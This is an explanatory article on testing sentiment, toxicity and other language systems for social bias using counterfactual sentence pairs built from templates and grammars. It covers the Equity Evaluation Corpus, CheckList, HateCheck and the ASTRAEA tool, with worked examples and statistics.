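# Testing Sentiment Analysis and Other Language Systems for Bias with Generated Sentences

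## What a bias probe for text systems tests

Sentiment analysis predicts the feeling that a text expresses. A system takes a text, such as a film review or an email, and returns a class (positive, neutral or negative) or a score. Google offers one as an online service. Its manual, Google Cloud's *Analyzing Sentiment*, gives the aim as finding the prevailing emotional opinion in a text, especially the writer's attitude. Scores run from −1.0 (negative) to 1.0 (positive), according to Google Cloud's *Natural Language API Basics*. The service does not identify particular emotions, so rage and grief both get negative scores.

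*BiasFinder* (Asyrofi, Yang and colleagues, 2021), which presents a tool for testing sentiment analysis systems for bias, lists politics, finance, business, education and healthcare among the fields that use them. Education researchers run sentiment analysis on students' comments about their teachers. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of that research since 2015, counts 149 studies that did so with classical machine learning, more than for any other pairing of task and technique. Employers run it on Slack messages and email to detect a drop in a team's mood, although the software cannot identify whether workload, a manager or a reorganization caused the drop, as Green (2026) reports in *Employee listening*. The European Union bans most AI systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as the voice. The ban does not cover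 systems that use only written text, as the law firm CMS explains in *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*.

Language systems learn from human writing, and they can learn to associate words for social groups with good or bad feelings. A bias probe is a set of generated sentences, with a scoring rule, used to test for these associations. Its basic unit is the counterfactual pair, two sentences that are the same except for a sensitive term and any words that must agree with it. A sensitive term is a word or phrase that signals a person's social group.

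*ASTRAEA*, a paper by Soremekun, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay on a tool that generates test sentences from a grammar, reports that in January 2021 Google's service scored "The CEO feels enraged" at −0.7 and "The cleaner feels enraged" at +0.6. Both sentences express anger. Only the job title differs, and changing it moved the score by more than half of the scale. One pair cannot establish that the service misread sentences about cleaners in general at that time, so a probe contains hundreds or thousands of sentences.

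### Why testers make up their sentences

A tester could instead collect real texts about different groups, have people label the sentiment of each, and compare the system's error rates. The first difficulty is sorting the texts. Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, point out that lists of identity terms miss coded references to a group and wrongly pick up words used in a second, innocent sense. Sorting by author is no easier. *Experiences from Creating a Benchmark for Sentiment Classification for Varieties of English* (2024) groups reviews by the country of posting, but acknowledges that not everyone who posts a review in Australia writes Australian English.

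Even if the labels existed, groups would still appear in different contexts. If the nurses in a collection of film reviews appear mostly in hospital dramas and the executives mostly in satires, a gap in sentiment between them may come from the films. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) considers the extreme case, in which two groups never share a context. No amount of such data would show what the system does when only the group changes.

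Economists who study hiring faced the same problem long before. Employers know more about applicants than researchers do, so two workers who look alike in a survey may have looked different to the employer. Some researchers ran audits, in which matched pairs of Black and white actors applied for the same jobs. But two actors are never identical, and the actors knew the purpose of the study. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) used fictitious resumes instead. The researchers sent nearly 5,000 resumes in response to more than 1,300 job ads in Boston and Chicago, and randomly assigned each resume a name that sounded white or African-American. Applicants with white names needed to send about 10 resumes to get one callback, while applicants with African-American names needed to send about 15. Because the names were assigned at random,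 the gap could come only from the names.

A bias probe applies this design to software. An employer would notice receiving the same resume under two names, but a sentiment system can process both versions of a sentence, so the tester can compare the results directly. The drawback is that a sentiment score on an invented sentence, unlike an employer's callback, is not a real decision.

Invented sentences also have no correct answers to test against. Nobody can say whether "The CEO feels enraged" deserves −0.7 or −0.9. Software engineers call this the lack of a test oracle, a means of telling whether a program's output is right. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed a way to test programs without one. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, the answer is hard to check. But if every link runs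 both ways, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest from B to A. The tester runs the program again with the end points swapped, and if the two distances differ, the program has a fault.

A metamorphic relation is a rule about how a system's outputs for related inputs must compare. A bias probe uses the rule that swapping the sensitive term must not change the output. The tester can check this without knowing the correct score for either sentence.

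The method misses errors when two wrong answers agree. A system that rated both the enraged CEO and the enraged cleaner as cheerful would show no bias on this test, even though both ratings are wrong. The relation must also hold in the domain being tested. Chen and his co-authors note that swapping the end points is not a valid test in a network with one-way links. Similarly, swapping two words is not a valid test of bias if the words themselves differ in the feeling they express.

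### The invariance rule

Asyrofi and colleagues write the relation out in full. Let f be the system, so that f(x) is its output for a text x. Let p(x) stand for the protected features of the text, the sensitive information that should have no bearing on its sentiment, and n(x) for everything else in it. Then, for any two texts x₁ and x₂:

if n(x₁) = n(x₂) and p(x₁) ≠ p(x₂), then f(x₁) = f(x₂).

In the example from Google's service, n is the frame "The … feels enraged" and p is the job title. In longer texts, p includes more than one word. When Asyrofi and colleagues change "Jake" to "Julia" in a film review, they must also change "his" to "her" and "he" to "she" for the new text to make sense. A pair of texts that breaks the rule is a fairness violation.

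The rule also applies to other language tasks. Soremekun and colleagues used it to test coreference resolution, which means working out which words in a text refer to the same person. One version of their test text reads "The farmer was passing by. He told the baker that the document was signed", and the other replaces "He" with "She". In January 2021, a system from AllenNLP, a software library for language research, linked "He" to the farmer but failed to link "She".

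The tester must decide what belongs in p, because the formula doesn't specify it. That decision is a moral and linguistic judgment that a particular word in a particular sentence ought to make no difference. Few people would object to that judgment in a sentence about an enraged cleaner. The formula is narrower than the idea behind it, which is that a decision should be the same in a world where the person had belonged to another group. Swapping a word leaves unchanged everything else that would have been different in that world.

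Strict equality suits systems that return a class. A system that returns a score may move by a hundredth when any word changes, and a tester who counted every such movement would find violations everywhere. The usual remedy is a tolerance, written τ (the Greek letter tau). For two texts a and a′ that are alike in all that matters to the task, the system passes if

|f(a) − f(a′)| ≤ τ.

The CEO and cleaner scores differ by 1.3, so the pair is a violation under any tolerance below 1.3. With a tolerance τ of 0.1, scores of 0.30 and 0.25 would pass. The tester chooses τ to fit the system and the inputs, and setting it too high can make a biased system appear unbiased.

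### Individual and group fairness

The invariance rule is a form of individual fairness, the demand that inputs alike in all that matters to the task get the same output. Group fairness is the demand that groups get a given outcome at equal rates. For a sentiment system it requires that texts about group a and texts about group b have the same probability of a positive label:

Pr(f(x) = positive | group a) = Pr(f(x) = positive | group b).

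The groups can also be linked to gender indirectly. *Software Fairness* (Soremekun, Papadakis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of comparing texts about jobs that people associate with men, such as doctor and farmer, with texts about jobs they associate with women, such as nurse and cleaner.

A system can meet the demand for groups and fail the one for individuals. Take four invented results:

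| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| The man feels furious. | negative |
| The woman feels furious. | positive |
| The man feels delighted. | positive |
| The woman feels delighted. | negative |

Men and women each get one positive label out of two, so the rates are equal and group fairness holds. Yet both counterfactual pairs break the invariance rule. Comparing the rates of positive labels also doesn't show that the men's labels are all correct and the women's all wrong. Because of this difference, the labels fail a stricter version of group fairness called equalized odds. *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines equalized odds as equal rates of true positives and equal rates of false positives across groups.

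If a probe consists only of matched pairs, strict individual fairness guarantees equal rates across groups, because each group supplies one member of every pair. This no longer holds if the test tolerates small differences between paired scores. For example, if every sentence about a man scored 0.04 and every sentence about a woman scored −0.04, all the pairs would pass at a tolerance of τ = 0.1, but a program that called every score above zero positive would label all the sentences about men positive and none of those about women. In real text, where the groups appear in different contexts, even strict invariance guarantees little. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* describes a classifier that gives identical outputs for every counterfactual pair but is accurate only in the contexts where one of the groups appears. Some testers therefore report both individual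 and group measures for the same models, as in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025).

### Which harm, and to whom

Researchers divide the harms of biased software into two kinds. An allocative harm occurs when a system withholds a resource or an opportunity, such as credit or a job, from members of a group. A representational harm occurs when a system demeans or stereotypes a group, or fails to recognize that it exists. Soremekun and colleagues aim their tool at representational harms. They give an example from BERT, a language model that can fill in a missing word. As of January 2021, its first choice for the gap in "The doctor took a plane to … hometown" was "his", with 70.0% confidence. When "nurse" replaced "doctor", its first choice was "her", with 69.1% confidence.

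It is harder to say which harm a gap in sentiment scores would cause. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) holds that language systems are less prone to allocative harm, because organizations do not typically use them to hand out resources. Workplace monitoring now casts some doubt on that claim. One expert Green interviewed expects managers to bring a data dashboard on their team to check-ins. If the dashboard showed an angry cleaner as content, a complaint might go unanswered. A bias probe measures only the score, not any harm that follows from it.

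Researchers across the field often measure something other than the harm that concerns them. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language systems, 15 of them on sentiment analysis. Thirty of the papers gave allocative harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what a generative system does from its effect on people, and defines representational harm as the effect. By that standard, a fairness violation is a behavior that may lead to harm.

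A second limit is that these probes test how a system handles text about a group, not how well it handles text by a group. The difference is easy to overlook because both problems are called racial bias or gender bias. Blodgett and colleagues give an example of each: sentiment scores that shift with the name in a sentence, and toxicity detectors that rate tweets as more offensive when they contain features of African-American English. In 2022, Rauh and colleagues sorted 17 benchmarks for language models by who could be harmed, and 14 of them included harm to the people a text was about.

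The harm to writers can be large. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested emotion detectors on African American Vernacular English. Among texts that lacked a given emotion, one detector, SpanEmo, wrongly found it in 25% of those with few features of the dialect and 60% of those with many. Newer language models have a similar weakness on other tasks. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took exam questions that models had answered correctly in Standard American English and rewrote them in other varieties of English. Accuracy fell in every variety, and the lowest was 78.4%, for Singaporean English on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

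A probe built from counterfactual pairs would miss all of this, because the tester writes both sentences in each pair in the same English. Using the first person does not help much, since "I am an Asian man" and "I am a black woman" describe different speakers but still use the tester's grammar and spelling.

### The steps of a probe

However the sentences come about, the work runs in the same order.

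1. Generate the sentences. The tester chooses the groups to compare and the sensitive terms that will signal them, then builds sentences around those terms. The Equity Evaluation Corpus, which *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) still gives as an example of the type, fills blanks in short templates. Other testers use a grammar, edit real text or have a language model write the sentences.
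2. Check them. People judge whether the sentences make sense and whether the terms signal the intended group. Bertrand and Mullainathan asked 30 people in Chicago about each name they planned to use. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which birth records marked as distinctively African-American but which many people did not hear that way.
3. Run the system on every sentence and record the outputs. This takes no access to the inside of the model, so outsiders can test a commercial service.
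4. Score the differences, either by counting the pairs that break the invariance rule or by comparing the groups' average outputs.
5. Interpret the result. The tester has to argue from a difference on invented sentences to the treatment of actual people, and for that argument needs to know what texts the system handles in use and what anyone does with its scores.

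## Sentences made from fill-in-the-blank templates

The simplest way to generate matched sentences is to write a template, which is a sentence with blanks, and fill each blank from a fixed list of words. A short program can turn "{person} feels {emotion word}" into "Latoya feels furious", "Adam feels furious" and every other combination of the two lists. The best-known set of template sentences for sentiment analysis is the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) describe in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*.

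### Building the Equity Evaluation Corpus

Kiritchenko and Mohammad wrote eleven short, grammatically simple templates. Seven have a blank for a person and a blank for an emotion word, as in "The conversation with {person} was {emotion word}". The other four have only the blank for a person and express no emotion, as in "I saw {person} in the market".

Sixty entries can fill the person blank. Forty are first names, ten for each combination of gender and race (African-American or European-American). They come from Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan's 2017 study of human-like biases in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in many language systems. One of the African-American names is Jerome, which had failed Bertrand and Mullainathan's check in Chicago. The other twenty entries are noun phrases in ten pairs, such as "my sister" and "my brother". These indicate gender but not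 race, so the corpus tests for racial bias only through names.

The emotion words cover anger, fear, joy and sadness. Four templates describe how a person feels and take words such as "annoyed" or "terrified". Three describe a situation or event and take words such as "outrageous" or "gloomy". Each kind of template has its own list of twenty words, five per emotion. Kiritchenko and Mohammad took the words from four categories of Roget's Thesaurus (Resentment, Fear, Cheerfulness and Dejection) and chose the words for feelings to vary in strength. The number of sentences follows from the lists:

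7 templates × 60 people × 20 emotion words + 4 templates × 60 people = 8,400 + 240 = 8,640.

Filling in the blanks without other changes produces some grammatical errors, such as "I made she feel angry" or "in a annoying situation", though English needs few corrections of this kind. Kiritchenko and Mohammad changed "she" and "he" to "her" and "him" where the person was the object of the verb, and "a" to "an" before a vowel sound. They also checked by hand that the sentences were grammatical.

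### The test on 219 submissions

SemEval is a series of competitions in which research teams build systems for the same language task. One task in 2018 was to read a tweet and rate the writer's anger, fear, joy, sadness and valence (how positive the writer felt), each from 0 to 1. Fifty teams submitted 219 sets of English predictions across the five ratings.

The organizers gave the teams two test sets. One contained tweets and determined the ranking. The other was the Equity Evaluation Corpus. The organizers told the teams only that its origin was unknown, and revealed its purpose after the competition. The teams had to run the same final system on both sets, so nobody could tune a system to pass the bias test.

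The seven emotional templates, with twenty words each, and the four neutral templates make 144 sentence frames. For gender, each frame gave eleven comparisons, for a total of 1,584 per submission. Ten were between paired noun phrases, and one was between the average score for the twenty women's names and the average for the twenty men's names. For race, each frame gave one comparison, between the average for the twenty African-American names and the average for the twenty European-American names, for a total of 144 per submission.

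Kiritchenko and Mohammad then ran a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference between paired scores is further from zero than chance would explain. At the usual threshold of 0.05, a test has a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists. They tested 219 submissions for both gender and race, so about 22 of the 438 tests would have crossed that threshold by chance even if no system were biased. They therefore counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.05 divided by the number of tests, or about 0.0001.

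Most submissions failed. The table gives the number with a significant difference in each direction.

| Rating | Submissions | Higher for women | Higher for men | Higher for African-American names | Higher for European-American names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 21 | 13 | 28 | 7 |
| Fear | 46 | 12 | 23 | 29 | 12 |
| Joy | 45 | 25 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| Sadness | 46 | 18 | 16 | 35 | 5 |
| Valence | 36 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 29 |

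About three-quarters of the submissions that rated an emotion, and 86% of those that rated valence, scored one gender consistently higher. Of the 219 submissions, 186 showed differences by race, compared with 167 by gender. More systems gave women higher scores for joy and anger, but more gave men higher scores for fear. Sentences with African-American names tended to get higher scores for anger, fear and sadness and lower ones for joy and valence. Kiritchenko and Mohammad note that these patterns match common stereotypes, including one that associates African Americans with negative emotions.

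The differences were mostly small. In submissions with a significant gender difference, the average gap was at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the largest gap on a single comparison was 0.34. The average gaps by race were smaller, at most 0.012 in submissions with a significant difference. This is partly because each race comparison averages over twenty names for each race, so if a system scored Latoya far too high and Ebony far too low, the errors would cancel out.

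The t-test also checks only for differences in a consistent direction, so it is a weaker requirement than the invariance rule. On the four emotion ratings, the systems that passed the gender test had larger average gaps between individual sentences (about 0.04 to 0.05) than those that failed (0.025 or less). The systems that passed did so because their errors went in both directions. Most of them also performed poorly on the tweets, so a pass often meant that a system was erratic rather than fair. The test also treats all 1,584 gender comparisons as independent, although each pair of noun phrases appears in 144 of them, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

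On the four neutral templates alone, only 29 of the 219 submissions showed a significant gender difference. These templates yield just 44 comparisons, too few to detect a small difference reliably, and the average gaps on them tended to be slightly larger than on the full set. The low count therefore doesn't show that the emotion words caused the bias.

The experiment could not establish where the biases came from, because the teams used many different word lists, embeddings and learning methods. Kiritchenko and Mohammad also trained a simple baseline system using only the competition's tweets. It too showed small biases, so some of the bias was in the tweets. But it gave higher anger, fear and sadness scores to sentences with European-American names, the opposite of what most submissions did, so the tweets alone probably don't explain the racial pattern.

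### Templates for toxicity and other tasks

The same technique works on systems that detect toxic comments, meaning rude remarks that drive people out of a discussion. Dixon, Li and colleagues found in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018) that early versions of a model trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages gave the sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments in the training data but only 0.5% of comments overall, and the model had learned to treat the word as a sign of toxicity.

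To measure the problem, Dixon and colleagues listed 51 identity terms, including "lesbian", "Muslim", "deaf" and "Canadian", and inserted such terms into templates. Some templates were harmless, such as "{identity} people are just like everyone else", and others were toxic, such as "I hate all {identity}". This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Each template has a correct label whichever term fills the blank, unlike the sentences in the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which have no correct scores. The tester can therefore compare the error rates for each term with the overall error rates, as Dixon and colleagues did with measures they call equality differences.

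Developers also used template sentences to check whether changes to a model had reduced its bias. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) reports results on 77,000 template sentences with 50 identity terms for two versions of the toxicity model in Perspective, a service that scores online comments. The newer version, trained with the mitigation methods of Dixon and colleagues, was less biased but still had some bias. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) lengthened the template sentences by adding neutral sentences to the end.

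CheckList, a testing method and software tool from Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) in *Beyond Accuracy*, treats bias as one of many possible failures in a language system, such as misreading negation or mishandling typing errors. The tester writes a template, and the software fills it with every combination of words from a set of lists. The software can also use a language model to suggest words. For "I really … the flight", the model suggests "enjoyed", "loved" and "regret", and the tester sorts them into positive and negative lists.

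CheckList includes three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, which is the same rule that bias probes use. A directional test makes a change that should move the output in a particular direction. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet about an airline should not make its sentiment more positive.

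In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues used these tests on commercial sentiment services. When they replaced one person's name with another in tweets about airlines, Google's service changed its result for 15.1% of the tweets, Amazon's for 9.1% and Microsoft's for 2.4%. They counted a change only if the label was different and the probability had moved by more than 0.1. Some swaps, such as Sharon to Erin, kept the gender the same. A system can be sensitive to names in general, so a tester who compares names from two groups needs to know how much the output changes between names from the same group.

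To test fairness, Ribeiro and colleagues used the template "I am a {protected} {noun}", which gives sentences such as "I am a black woman". The commercial services correctly rated all of these sentences neutral. A version of BERT trained on film reviews always rated them negative when the protected term was "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and positive when it was "Asian" or "straight". That model had learned only from positive and negative examples, so it rarely rated anything neutral, and this made its bias visible. By comparison, the services' neutral ratings are weak evidence of fairness. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that passing such simple tests does not show that a system is fair.

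A template for question answering showed a much larger effect. Ribeiro and colleagues gave another BERT model texts such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who was a doctor. The model wrongly chose the man in 89.1% of these cases. When the man was the doctor and the woman was not, it wrongly chose the woman in 3.2%. With "secretary" in place of "doctor", it wrongly chose the woman 60.5% of the time and the man 4.0%.

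### Templates in other languages

Many languages mark grammatical gender, so a template that works in English may produce ungrammatical sentences when translated. English uses "angry" for both men and women, but in Spanish an angry man is "enfadado" and an angry woman is "enfadada", so the template needs a separate word list for each gender. In other sentences, the adjective describes something other than the person. In the Spanish version of "The conversation with him was irritating", the adjective must agree with the feminine noun "conversación", regardless of the person's gender.

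Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Beyond English*, worked with native speakers to translate the Equity Evaluation Corpus templates into Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and German. The German version needed rules for gender agreement and for noun endings that change with the noun's role in the sentence. In Spanish, some emotion words go only with the verb "to be" and others only with "to have". Chinese has neither gender agreement nor changing word endings, but it does not use words like "himself" as English does, so the template "{person} found himself/herself in a {emotion word} situation" became roughly "{person} was in a {emotion word} situation".

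Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues read 200 generated sentences per language, corrected the templates and lists, and repeated the check. The finished sets contain 3,200 to 4,928 gender pairs per language, and every language except Chinese also has pairs for race or immigrant status. In most of these additional pairs, one sentence names a minority and the other leaves the group unstated, because people rarely mention that someone belongs to the majority. For example, the Japanese set compares a conversation with "that Korean person" to one with "that person". Leaving the majority group unstated sounds more natural, but it means the two sentences also differ in whether they mention a group at all.

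The sets revealed gender bias in all four languages, and bias by race or immigrant status in the three that had pairs to test for it. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained systems on Amazon reviews to give a rating from 1 to 5. They compared older systems, trained only on the reviews, with systems built on language models already trained on large amounts of other text. The older systems were more biased, and their errors were more extreme. The older German system's rating often went from very positive to very negative when a sentence was changed to mention a minority group instead of the majority. The ratings from systems built on language models showed many smaller changes instead.

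Gender can also affect tests of other kinds of bias when templates are translated. "A Mexican" could be a man or a woman, but a Spanish translator must choose between "mexicano" and "mexicana". If the translator always picks the masculine form, a test of nationality bias will measure only bias about Mexican men. To avoid this, Levy, John and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Biases and the Impact of Multilingual Training across Multiple Languages*, rewrote existing English templates to specify gender, as in "Everyone hates Jewish women", and made a male and a female version of each. Human translators then produced matching versions in Italian, Chinese, Hebrew and Spanish, and other native speakers checked them. The set has 63 templates and covers race, religion, nationality and gender.

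With parallel sentences, researchers can see whether a model treats the same group differently depending on the language. In one example from Levy and colleagues, a multilingual version of BERT rated "As a Black woman, she feels hopeless" positive in English and negative in Chinese. For an Asian woman, the labels were reversed. In English, Spanish, Chinese and Italian, both models in the study scored sentences about Black people less positively than the average across racial groups. The models also tended to favor the groups that dominate where a language is spoken, such as Christians in Italian.

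Levy and colleagues found no significant difference between men and women on the sentences that mentioned only gender, but there were just 54 of them. They also acknowledge that comparing a language with grammatical gender to one without it is not entirely fair.

### Template sets in use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the Equity Evaluation Corpus, now often to test general-purpose language models. *No LLM is Free From Bias* (2025) reports emotion-intensity scores from four small models on the corpus's templates. For the word "displeasing", TinyLlama, the smallest model, gave scores of 67.06 for men and 43.49 for women, while a larger Llama model gave 28.33 and 31.43. Some of these gaps may be noise because the models generated their answers partly at random.

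Other template sets test the text that a model writes. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (2025) describes 300 prompts made by filling blanks for gender and nationality. A sentiment analysis system then scores the model's answers. Earlier probes tested this type of software for bias, and its own biases could affect the scores. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) includes two older template sets, WinoBias and HolisticBias, among its benchmarks. WinoBias tests whether a model links pronouns to occupations by stereotype, and HolisticBias inserts descriptions of people into short sentences.

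HateCheck is a suite of test sentences for hate speech detectors. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) took the 421 HateCheck templates that exist in identical form for seven groups and ran them on four language models in September 2026. All four had an average accuracy above 95% across hateful and harmless sentences. But changing only the group named changed the verdict on 10.5% of the hateful templates for Hy4 Preview, 6.2% for DeepSeek Flash, 2.2% for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.9% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

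The models missed hateful statements about women most often. Hy4's miss rate was 8.3 percentage points higher for women than for the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek's was 4.4 points higher. Researchers had reported a similar gap in older classifiers in 2021. Wang and Song also asked the models for reasons. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women, the reason it gave was that the statement did not target a group or reflected personal dislike, while for at least one other group it labeled the same words an attack on a protected group. Giving the models a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not eliminate the gap.

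Newer sets also use longer texts. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) describes an experiment on 19 models with 211 short biographies, each with a blank for a name. The 200 names cover five ethnic groups and come from data built on voter records in six Southern US states. The paired biographies still differ only in the name, but they are much longer than sentences like "Latoya feels furious".

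### What templates gain and lose

The main advantage of a template is control, as Wang and Song's study shows. On the full HateCheck suite, the models seemed to flag harmless sentences about some groups more often than others. Most of that difference disappeared when Wang and Song kept only the templates that exist for all seven groups. It had come from reclaimed slurs, insulting words that members of a group use about themselves, which the suite includes for only some of the groups.

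A template also fixes the intended emotion. "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking" was written to be sad, so no one has to pay people to label it. A tester can therefore also catch cases where a system gives both sentences in a pair the same wrong answer, which the invariance rule misses.

Templates also make tests quick to write. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to test a model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Those who worked without help wrote an average of 5.8 tests with about 7 examples each. Those who had CheckList's templates and its list of things to test wrote an average of 13.5 tests with about 198 examples each. Translation is quick too. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues needed about a week to develop and refine their process, but translating each set took only about four hours.

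However, a large set of generated sentences can have little variety. The 8,640 sentences of the Equity Evaluation Corpus come from eleven templates, and adding another hundred names would not add any new sentence structures. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* describes this as trading linguistic variety for control. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues recommend testing several paraphrases of each template, because results can depend on the wording.

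The sentences are also much shorter and plainer than most reviews or emails, and only one of the eleven templates in the corpus, the one with "himself" or "herself", mentions a person more than once. A real review of a film about a woman may contain her name, "actress" and a dozen uses of "she" and "her". Kiritchenko and Mohammad point out that several gendered words together may have a bigger effect than the single word they changed, but they cannot measure that effect with their templates.

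## Sentences generated from a grammar

A template fixes everything in a sentence except its blanks, so a tester who wants a new structure has to write a new template. A context-free grammar, which can also vary the structure, is a set of rules that builds sentences by replacing each category symbol, such as "job" or "emotion", with one of its listed alternatives. Software testers had already used grammars to generate input for programs that read web addresses or arithmetic. ASTRAEA, the tool that found the example of the enraged CEO and cleaner, uses one to test for bias.

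### Rules, terminals and derivation trees

Here is a small invented grammar for testing sentiment analysis:

```
Sentence → "The" Job Verb Emotion Ending
Job      → "CEO" | "cleaner" | "farmer"
Verb     → "feels" | "looks"
Emotion  → Positive | Negative
Positive → "happy" | "excited"
Negative → "enraged" | "gloomy"
Ending   → "." | "after talking to the" Job "."
```

Each line is a production rule. The symbol on the left can become any of the alternatives on the right. Vertical bars separate the alternatives. The words in quotation marks are terminals, which appear in the finished sentence. The other symbols are nonterminals, which the program still has to replace.

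*Sample-Free Learning of Input Grammars for Comprehensive Software Fuzzing* (Gopinath, Mathis and colleagues, 2018) explains how to generate text from such rules. The program starts with one symbol, here "Sentence", and keeps replacing nonterminals until only terminals remain. Some rules refer to themselves, as when an arithmetic grammar lets an expression consist of two expressions joined by a plus sign. To stop such a rule from expanding forever, the program prefers alternatives that lead to terminals once it reaches a set maximum length.

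A derivation tree records the choices behind one sentence:

```
Sentence
├── "The"
├── Job ────── "cleaner"
├── Verb ───── "feels"
├── Emotion ── Negative ── "enraged"
└── Ending ─── "."
```

To make a counterfactual pair, the program replaces "cleaner" with "CEO" in the "Job" branch and keeps the rest of the tree the same. This gives "The cleaner feels enraged" and "The CEO feels enraged."

The seven rules generate 3 × 2 × 4 × (1 + 3) = 96 sentences. In 72 of them, the ending mentions a second person. Adding "all day." as a third ending produces 24 more sentences, because the new ending combines with every job, verb and emotion.

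In a context-free grammar, the choices for a symbol do not depend on the words around it, so the grammar can produce "The farmer feels happy after talking to the farmer." Pronouns cause more trouble. If one rule picks a name and another picks "himself" or "herself", the name and pronoun will not match in many sentences unless the tester writes separate rules for men and women.

The tree also shows which rule produced each word, so the program can count how often each word appears in a failed test. If pairs that mention a CEO fail far more often than pairs that mention a farmer, the tester knows to examine the pairs that mention a CEO. A tester could keep the same count with templates, but a grammar makes this easy for every category of word in every sentence structure.

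A grammar's rules limit how varied its sentences can be. Soremekun and colleagues took sentence structures for ASTRAEA from existing test sets, including the Equity Evaluation Corpus and WinoBias. Two of their examples, "I saw Tia in the market" and "Tia made me feel disappointed", follow templates by Kiritchenko and Mohammad.

### How ASTRAEA works

One researcher wrote the first grammar in 30 to 45 minutes, using job titles from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and names from the Social Security Administration. Two others checked the rules and samples of the output. Adapting the grammar to another language task took 10 to 15 minutes. ASTRAEA then works in six steps:

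1. Choose the sensitive rule. The tester picks the rule whose words the tool will swap, such as "Job" in the grammar above. The tester can also restrict other rules, for example so that every noun is an occupation.
2. Generate a sentence at random, with every alternative in a rule equally likely.
3. Mutate it. The tool replaces the sensitive word with another from the same rule.
4. Compare the outputs. A sentiment system must give both sentences the same label. A system that fills in a missing word must give "his" nearly the same confidence in both sentences, within a tolerance τ, and likewise "her".
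5. After a few thousand tests, compute each word's error rate, which is the share of tests containing the word that ended in a violation.
6. Generate more sentences, this time favoring words with high error rates.

In the last step, the probability of choosing a word w is proportional to its error rate e(w):

P(w) = e(w) / (sum of the error rates of all words in the rule).

Suppose that "CEO", "cleaner" and "farmer" had error rates of 30%, 12% and 8%. The tool first chose each word a third of the time. It would now choose "CEO" 60% of the time, "cleaner" 24% and "farmer" 16%. It would no longer choose a word that had no violations in the random phase.

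A word, such as a job title, can have a high error rate even when the tool swaps a different word in the sentence. In one test of coreference resolution, the tool generated "The CEO was talking. He asked the designer about horse racing" and replaced "He" with "She". NeuralCoref, the system under test, linked "He" to the CEO but failed to link "She" in 98% of the sentences that mentioned a CEO.

The second phase concentrates on words that have already led to errors, so its error rate overstates how often the system fails on the grammar's sentences in general. A tester who wants to estimate that overall rate should use only the random phase.

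### Which words stand out

ASTRAEA also gives the tester a list of words with unusual error rates. To decide what is unusual, it uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how widely a set of numbers varies. Let eᵢ be the error rate of word i, and let m be the median of all the error rates in the rule. Then

MAD = median of |eᵢ − m|, and

anomaly index of word i = (eᵢ − m) / MAD.

The tool flags a word if its index is above 2 or below −2. The table applies this rule to invented error rates for seven jobs.

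| Job | Error rate | Distance from median | Anomaly index | Index with MAD × 1.4826 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 8% | 3 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Baker | 9% | 2 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Farmer | 10% | 1 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Teacher | 11% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cleaner | 12% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Lawyer | 16% | 5 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| CEO | 30% | 19 | 9.5 | 6.4 |

The median error rate is 11%. The distances from it, in order, are 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 19, so the MAD is 2 percentage points. The tool would flag "lawyer" and "CEO". If the error rate for "CEO" were 90% instead of 30%, the median and the MAD would stay the same. The standard deviation would increase, which could make other unusual words harder to detect.

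The last column shows a problem with the cut-off. Soremekun and colleagues justify it by stating that, in normally distributed data, a value with an index beyond 2 has a more than 95% chance of being an outlier. But a cut-off of 2 corresponds to the usual 95% range only if the tester first multiplies the MAD by 1.4826 to estimate the standard deviation, and their published formula omits this factor. In normal data the MAD is about 0.67 standard deviations, so an index of 2 is only about 1.35 standard deviations from the median. About 18% of ordinary values therefore have an index beyond 2, compared with less than 5% if the formula includes the factor.

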